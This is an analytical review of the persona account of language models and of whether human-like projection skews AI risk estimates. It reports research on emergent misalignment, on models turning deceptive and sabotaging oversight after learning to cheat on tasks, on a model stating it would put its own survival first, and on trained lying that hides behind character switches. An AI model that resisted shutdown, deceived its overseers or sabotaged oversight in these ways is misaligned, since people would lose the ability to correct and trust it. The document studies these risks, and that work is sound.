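*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposed a way to use psychological words for chatbots without taking them literally. A chatbot's input begins with a description of a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as that character would. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. On this account, the model was playing a character with a survival instinct, drawing on the plentiful human dialogue and science fiction in its training text.

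Shanahan and colleagues think a language model keeps many possible characters open, whereas an actor usually settles on one in advance. They compare this with a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot "thinks of" an object. If the user gives up, the chatbot will name something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never chose one at the start.

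The account also gives a practical way to distinguish three kinds of false statement. A model that is making something up will vary its answer when the user regenerates it, while a model that has learned something false will give much the same answer each time. A model playing a dishonest character will adapt its falsehoods to what each listener knows. For example, a model playing a crooked car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age.

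Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model playing a character that wants to survive can still do real damage if it has access to email or a bank account. Their paper is about models that have only learned to predict text, and they were unsure how far the role-play account applies after further training. They cited an experiment in which training on people's ratings sometimes made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation.

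### Anthropic's persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic extend the role-play account to current AI assistants. They claim that a model first learns to simulate a huge range of characters from its training text, and that further training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They think it is a mistake to assume that the network has human traits, but reasonable to talk about the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as we do with those of a character in a novel.

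Some odd behaviour fits this view. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues also describe a Claude model that ran a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order in person, and said it was wearing a jacket and tie. Human characters often make such claims, and it is hard to see why training an assistant would reward them.

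Models also pick up traits from fictional machines. When Marks and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 continue a thought that began "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", it named making paperclips. This shows that the standard example of a dangerous AI is now part of the material from which models build an AI character. It doesn't show that Claude had a secret goal, since the prompt supplied one. Marks and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the early training text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

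### Emergent misalignment

The persona account predicts that training a model to give a certain answer will make the Assistant more like the kind of character who would give it.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and argued that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. On the persona account, someone who secretly puts flaws into other people's programs is probably malicious in other ways, so the training made the whole character more malicious.

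Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. After being trained to give incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

Wang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, then looked for the cause inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. Of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most and ended up with ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest of these features responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing this "toxic persona" feature in an ordinary GPT-4o made the model malicious,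 and reducing it in a misaligned model made that model less malicious. Training on 200 examples of harmless code also removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on four openly available models. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and used another AI model to grade the answers. Between 17 and 35 percent of the answers were misaligned after training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, compared with at most one in 240 after training on good advice in the same fields. Increasing a single feature in Google's Gemma 3 model made 62 percent of its answers misaligned. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so this was not a side effect of altering the network.

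These experiments are the best evidence for the second kind of resemblance. An internal state that the model uses to represent nasty characters also makes the model itself behave nastily across many subjects, much as malice does in a person. But the experiments test only part of malice's role in people, who may also hold grudges or wait years for revenge.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for the text that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these pages did not reliably make the models malicious. The highest rate of malicious answers was under 5 percent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers a third of the time. Training on the same material after a language model had rewritten it as questions and answers produced rates of up to about 11 percent, with few incoherent answers. Perhaps the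 models had already learned to represent villains, and the question-and-answer format taught them to play one as the Assistant. The effect may also depend on some property of machine-written text.

### One malicious character or several?

If narrow training replaces a helpful character with a malicious one, the new character should be recognizable in everything the model does. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by training six versions of one model on different kinds of harmful data. They then asked each version whether it was more like a well-behaved AI or a badly behaved one.

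The versions trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports chose the badly behaved AI at least 96 percent of the time. Those trained on insecure code, legal advice or security advice chose the well-behaved AI every time. Yet the legal and security versions were just as harmful as the first group. When asked each test question ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to more than 90 percent of the questions.

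A defender of the persona account could call the second group hypocrites, since human swindlers also claim to be honest. But the account did not predict which kinds of training would produce hypocrites and which would produce models that openly admit to being bad. Weckauff and colleagues also found early signs that the network represents harmful behaviour and self-description separately, so one can change without the other.

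Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that harmful training also damages the model's ability to play characters in general. They had GPT-4o play 100 different people and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. The share of its answers at one end of the scale was 19 percent before the extra training, 48 percent after training on secure code, and 73 percent after training on insecure code. Its answers when playing the same person also became less consistent. The model could still look up numbers in a table perfectly, so it had not lost the ability to follow instructions. Human psychology is a poor guide here, because a person who becomes malicious does not usually get worse at imitating other people.

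### Centaur

The experiments on misalignment compare models with characters, but researchers can also use psychological experiments to compare models directly with people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected data from 160 experiments in which about 60,000 participants made more than ten million choices. They described each experiment in words and trained Meta's Llama 3.1 to predict the participants' choices, naming the resulting model Centaur.

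They trained it on 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest, and then on experiments that were not in the training data. The table shows the typical probability that each model gave to the choice a person actually made. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the published scores.)

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialized psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
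| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A gambling task with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur did better than the specialized models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The Llama column is more informative about ordinary AI assistants, because these assistants aren't trained on psychological data. Llama had learned mostly from ordinary text, yet it predicted people's choices almost as well as models that psychologists had built for the purpose. Some of this success may be due to the setup, which showed the models each participant's earlier choices. A system can do quite well by continuing the pattern in those choices without having any of the traits that caused it.

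Most criticism of Centaur concerns the gap between matching human behaviour and sharing its causes. According to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software* (2025), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method would fit almost any data with regular patterns, including data not produced by people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that if we compared only outputs, we would judge a system that thinks and one that doesn't to be equal.

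Wei Liu and Nai Ding question whether Centaur understands the experiments' instructions. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* reports the suspicion that Centaur was just very good at memorizing patterns. If so, it might keep predicting the usual choices even when new instructions would lead people to choose differently.

Binz and colleagues partly answer the charge that Centaur would fit anything. In a set of economic games, it predicted people's moves 64 percent of the time but an artificial player's only 35 percent, and the human participants also found the artificial player harder to predict. So what Centaur learned is specific to people. But the resemblance is still in its output, and the test of digits suggests that the underlying memory is nothing like ours.

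### Predicting people without resembling them

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that learning to predict many humans does not make a system human. A detective can predict burglars well without wanting to steal anything. A language model also has to predict chemists, children and chess players, sometimes on the same page, which no single person can do. We therefore can't assume that a model is like a person inside just because its predictions are good, although it may be.

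Research on reading supports them. Psychologists can use a language model to estimate how predictable each word in a text is, then test how well those estimates explain people's reading behaviour. Oh and Linzen (2026) report that as models have improved at predicting the next word, their estimates have become worse at explaining how people read. They think this is because the models now predict words much better than people can, since they have been trained on far more text and retain it better. In this case, more training on human text made the models less like human readers.

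Models also make mistakes that few people would make. Some that are good at advanced mathematics have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect, then that it was correct, and apologized for the confusion. Marks and colleagues reply that an author who thinks water boils at 50°C may write a scientist who says so. The mistake comes from the author's limits and is not evidence about whether the scientist is a human-like character. This reply is reasonable for arithmetic, but it makes the theory harder to test. If human-like behaviour counts as evidence that the Assistant is human-like, and any other behaviour counts as a fault in the network, few observations could count against the theory.

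### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a more serious challenge to the persona account, because it can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human examples. Programs that learned chess and Go only by playing against themselves had no characters to imitate. Developers now train language models extensively with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, so the models might acquire goals that don't belong to any character.

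Marks and colleagues expect this to become more likely as such training grows. They argue that, for now, training can more easily adapt the characters a network already has than build a new source of goals, just as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They add that their account did not seem to become less useful in 2025, when companies greatly increased this kind of training, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

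Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can itself bring out a character. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, without showing it any examples of malicious text, and it became broadly malicious. In its written reasoning, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly malicious, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

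If the network has goals outside the Assistant character, studying the Assistant's personality won't reveal them. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is like an alien actor with its own aims, who could drop the role at any time. At the other, it only simulates characters and has no aims. In between, it may have learned a simple rule for switching between characters.

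They illustrate the last possibility with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events up to 2020. Suppose developers train a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The user would still be misled, but because Bob would be telling the truth as he knows it, someone looking for signs of a guilty conscience would not find any.

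Marks and colleagues also tested whether Claude's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss decides between a harmless task about dice and a program for poisoning a city's water. It wrote "heads", which meant the dice, 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Before its assistant training, the same network usually gave the two results about equal chances over many versions of the test. The preference therefore affected text outside the Assistant's own turns, but each of the views can explain this, so the test doesn't decide between them.

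### Where human psychology helps and where it fails

Human psychology has been most useful for predicting what a model will learn from a given lesson. If developers train a model on the same insecure code but add a request for insecure code to each prompt, it does not become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this with children, who may become bullies if praised for bullying, but not if praised for playing a bully in a school play. The comparison also suggests that developers who want a model to keep its instructions confidential should train it to say that it can't reveal them, since training it to claim that it has none would teach it to lie. These explanations would be more impressive if someone had published them before the experiments, but developers can use them to plan training.

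Psychology has been much less useful for predicting a model's memory, its mistakes in arithmetic, or whether a harmful model will describe itself as harmful. In people, these depend on a brain and life history that the model doesn't have.

The comparison with people may also fail on survival, where the stakes are highest. A person who wants to stay alive wants to protect one particular body. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model playing a character with a survival instinct could try to protect the computers it runs on, every copy now in use, only the copy in the present conversation, or a saved record that someone could restart later. A character that cared only about the saved record might not mind being switched off, while one that cared about the computers might try to stop anyone from replacing them. So even if we were right that such a character wants to survive, we might not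 be able to predict what it will do.

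## Does projecting human psychology distort estimates of AI risk?

Anyone who estimates the risk from AI has to guess how machines that nobody has built yet would behave, and the mind we know best is our own. Boudry thinks many AI experts project human nature onto these machines and end up too worried. He could be right about the projection but wrong about its effect, since some human traits would make a machine safer.

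### When people see minds in things

Very simple cues are enough to make people see a mind. The psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed participants an animation of simple moving shapes, such as triangles, and the participants described a scene of pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews this experiment along with later work on machines.

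In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that people anthropomorphize more when their knowledge of humans comes to mind easily and seems to fit, when they want to explain or predict something's behaviour, and when they lack company. A chatbot brings humans to mind because it uses language, and few of its users have any other way to predict what it will do.

The psychologist Justin Barrett offers an evolutionary explanation, arguing that false alarms harmed our ancestors less than missed predators did. Suppose a rustling bush hides a predator one time in 50, running away does 1 unit of harm, and staying does 100 units if the predator is there. Staying then does 2 units of harm on average, so it is better to run every time, even though 49 alarms out of 50 are false. If Barrett is right, we should distrust our first impression that something has intentions.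 But the impression is sometimes correct, and running can be sensible even when the impression is probably wrong.

Language strengthens the impression of a mind. In the 1960s, users of Joseph Weizenbaum's simple chatbot ELIZA attributed understanding and empathy to it. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but not with current language models. Freire and colleagues reply that better conversation may just make the illusion more convincing, and that people may still fall for it even when they know they are talking to a program.

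People differ in how they project human psychology onto machines, so a risk analyst cannot correct for it by subtracting one standard bias. Freire and colleagues describe a study of how people interpret scenes of humans interacting with robots. Among East Asian participants, those who believed more strongly that objects can have a spirit were more willing to attribute thought to robots, but no more willing to attribute emotion. Western participants showed the opposite pattern.

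Most of this research is about how people react to something they can see or talk to. Someone who spends months on an argument about future machines has time to question a first impression. However, Freire and colleagues note that even experts use words that imply understanding or agency when these are the things in dispute.

### Errors in both directions

Some writers attribute human feelings to machines in ways that raise estimates of the risk. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, cite one that assumes AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". But a program could record that its run ends at midnight without preferring that it end at any other time.

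Expecting a machine to have common sense or a conscience, by contrast, lowers estimates of AI risk. An office assistant who hears "get rid of the old files" knows not to destroy the tax records, but an intelligent machine might not understand or care about this. Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, may be projecting a conscience when she expects a superintelligence to care about our values. But she could have a better reason, such as that language models learn from human writing.

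People can also project human limits onto machines and so underestimate them. Yudkowsky, already among the people most worried about AI, warned against anthropomorphism in a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In one of his examples, people tend to picture a scale of intelligence with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other, although the two are very close together among all possible minds. They may therefore be surprised by how quickly AI gets from one to the other.

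Deterrence also restrains humans. Governments avoid attacking each other partly because the victim would know where to strike back. Carlsmith points out in his report on power-seeking AI that an AI system may have no "return address" to strike, and that it might survive conditions that people could not. He adds that people would have advantages too, since the world's infrastructure is built for human use.

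The opposite error to projection is denying a trait that is really there. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this "anthropodenial" in the case of animals. Descartes made a similar mistake about machines. He thought no machine could use words appropriately in the endless variety of situations that people can, and he took this ability as evidence of reason. Language models now hold conversations on almost any subject, so he was wrong about what machines could do, whether or not doing it requires reason.

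Denying that machines have minds can be dangerous when it assumes that a machine that can't feel can't plan. Psychologists who study how people attribute minds distinguish experience, such as pain and hunger, from agency, such as planning and self-control. A machine without experience may still be able to plan, so Searle was wrong to dismiss the danger from unconscious machines.

### How far Carlsmith's estimate moves

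These errors would matter less if researchers could calculate the risk from data. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for this, and that each estimate depends on one person's judgment about matters such as how hard AI is to control. But some people explain the steps behind their estimates, so we can see how much the results depend on assumptions about agency and goals.

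*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. They concern AI systems that plan, understand power and surpass the best people at tasks that bring power. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The table shows his April 2021 figures and the effect of halving or doubling the three that depend most on claims about agency and goals.

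| Premise | Depends mainly on agency or goals? | Carlsmith | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | No | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | Yes | 80% | 40% | 100% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | Yes | 40% | 20% | 80% |
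| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | Yes | 65% | 32.5% | 100% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | No | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | No | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | | **5.1%** | **0.6%** | **19.8%** |

The premise about incentives belongs with the other two because Carlsmith doubts it mainly on the grounds that collections of specialized systems might do the work instead, as Drexler argues. The premises about building and misbehaviour depend on what goals training produces and whether those goals lead to power-seeking.

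The total varies by a factor of about 30, partly because the changes all go in the same direction. That is a reasonable assumption about projection, because someone who imagines AI as an ambitious person is likely to overestimate the probability of all three premises, and multiplying these probabilities compounds the error.

Doubling the probabilities is crude, however. It would take two of the figures above 100 percent, so the table caps them at 100 percent, a certainty nobody could justify. Changing the odds instead avoids this problem. A probability of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1. Doubling the odds to 8 to 1 gives 89 percent, and halving them to 2 to 1 gives 67 percent. If we do this for all three premises, the total ranges from 2.0 to 9.9 percent.

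Errors can also cancel out, so a moderate estimate does not prove that the person who made it avoided projection. Suppose someone projects common sense onto machines and halves the probability of the premise about the difficulty of building safe ones, but also projects ambition and raises the probability of the premise about damage to 100 percent. The resulting estimate is 4.0 percent, close to Carlsmith's own figure.

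We shouldn't assume that Carlsmith's figures need correcting in either direction. He says that an AI wouldn't have to hate people to harm them, since harming them might help it achieve its goals. His figures therefore shouldn't be lowered on the grounds that they assume malice. He also calls pretending to be safe "a fairly specific behavior" that only some systems would have reason to adopt.

His own uncertainty is at least as large as the effect of our changes. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent, but the revised report keeps the original figures for the six premises, so we can't tell from it whether he had changed his mind about goals or about something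 else, such as how soon people could build such systems.

### Tools and agents

If projection explained why some experts worry more than others, worried experts should be much more likely to expect AI to have a drive to survive. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides some evidence from a survey emailed to 1,090 people who worked on or studied AI, of whom 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for four of them.

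| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

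Safety researchers scored only about a third of a point higher than the others on expecting AI to have a drive for self-preservation. The groups differed by about one and a half points on whether people can turn AI off, and by up to two points on whether the risks are overstated. They disagreed much more about control than about drives, which is some evidence against Boudry's explanation.

The evidence is weak because the sample of safety researchers was tiny. Each of their nine average scores is a whole number divided by seven, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers Field surveyed came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Experts with an interest in the subject may also have been more likely to reply.

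The statement about drives is ambiguous too. Someone could agree with it because they imagine AI as an animal that fears death, or because they accept the argument that staying in operation helps with almost any task. About half of all participants agreed, although 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Some may have worked out the argument themselves, while others may have been projecting.

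Field concludes that experts hold one of two views, which he calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Those who thought AI would be a tool also tended to think that they could turn it off and that others overstated the risks. But correlated answers don't show that experts form two separate camps, and many may be somewhere in between. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that acts with some independence towards goals that people have given it. The agent that repairs a program is an example, since it is less passive than a hammer but less independent than a person.

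Field also suggests that unfamiliarity with safety research may explain much of the scepticism. Participants who knew the term "instrumental convergence" well were less likely to think that AI would be a tool without goals (29 percent, against 41 percent of the others). They also tended to disagree that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Worry could also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse.

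Field tried to separate these possibilities with an experiment within the survey, randomly assigning participants one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Participants' opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the texts' effects were too small to be reliable. This result doesn't support the theory that ignorance causes scepticism, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test of it.

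### Why forecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer to persuade each other. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The other two sceptics and all the concerned participants were experts in relevant fields. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant 31.

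The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Members of each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so the disagreement wasn't just a misunderstanding.

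The disagreement also had little to do with the meaning of "superintelligence". The survey defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that someone would build such AI by 2100 was 90 percent, and the concerned group's was 88 percent.

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement about the risk:

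- How long it will take for AI to become far more capable than people in all relevant domains.
- How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction.
- Whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI.
- How well society will respond to the danger.

Only the disagreement about goals depends directly on AI psychology. At the end of the study, the concerned group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics'. If Carlsmith's three premises about agency and goals accounted for that whole gap, the groups would have to differ by a factor of about 5.5 on each premise. Projection could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

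The study does contain one sign of the reasoning Boudry criticizes. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans spread to new continents and many large mammals died out. This treats AI as a rival species, which it may not be. Carlsmith calls a similar argument about chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. People can also choose much of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

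The sceptics, by contrast, started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. Many still expected serious harm eventually. For a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the sceptics' median probability was 30 percent, compared with 40 percent for the concerned group. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force that determines what happens was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

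Theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, who said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. One of the most useful questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

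### Are AI experts psychologically naive?

Boudry claims that many AI experts know too little about psychology and biology, and that this makes them overestimate AI risk. The first claim is plausible, since a specialist in neural networks may never have studied how animals acquire goals. To test the second, we would have to compare the risk estimates of people trained in different disciplines. Neither survey does this, because Field compared people in different jobs within AI, and Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their opinions.

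Bareis and colleagues give Boudry some support. They find that human-like conceptions of AI are common in the papers they reviewed, and that few of those papers draw on the humanities or social sciences. But they don't report how many papers make this mistake, and their broad notion of anthropomorphism includes testing machines against people at games, which doesn't attribute human motives to the machines. Their sample left out books and online essays, where much of the debate takes place, but included work by several philosophers who disagree with one another. According to Bareis and colleagues, Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while Thorstad rejects the growth assumptions behind predictions of superintelligence.

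Individual cases don't fit a simple pattern either. The biologists who warned about evolvable AI know a great deal about natural selection. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction, took his first degree in experimental psychology. Daniel Kahneman, who won a Nobel Prize for research on human judgment, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), which Field cites as an example of the worried side. On the other side, LeCun, a specialist in neural networks, makes almost the same argument about evolved drives as Pinker, a psychologist. These examples show that knowing about minds doesn't guarantee scepticism, but they don't show which opinion is more common in each field.

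Social influence may matter as much as training. Carlsmith acknowledges that the people he talks to most about AI risk, including friends and colleagues, mostly worry about it, and that this probably affects his judgment in ways he can't fully correct. In the forecasting study, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Relying on peers could be a sensible way to learn from people one trusts, but it could also allow errors to persist, including in a group of sceptical psychologists.

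The relevant expertise also differs from premise to premise. A biologist can help judge whether a certain kind of selection would likely produce a drive to survive, and a philosopher can point out that "goal" changes meaning partway through an argument. Neither has special insight into whether a company would withdraw a profitable system after an accident, which affects Carlsmith's estimate just as much.

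Researchers could test Boudry's claim more directly by adapting Field's reading experiment. They could teach one group of AI experts how evolution produces animal drives, teach another how planning can make survival useful without such drives, and give a third unrelated material. Before and after, everyone would estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's premises. If the lessons on evolution lowered the estimates for power-seeking and the lessons on planning didn't raise them, Boudry would have good evidence that projection had inflated the initial estimates.
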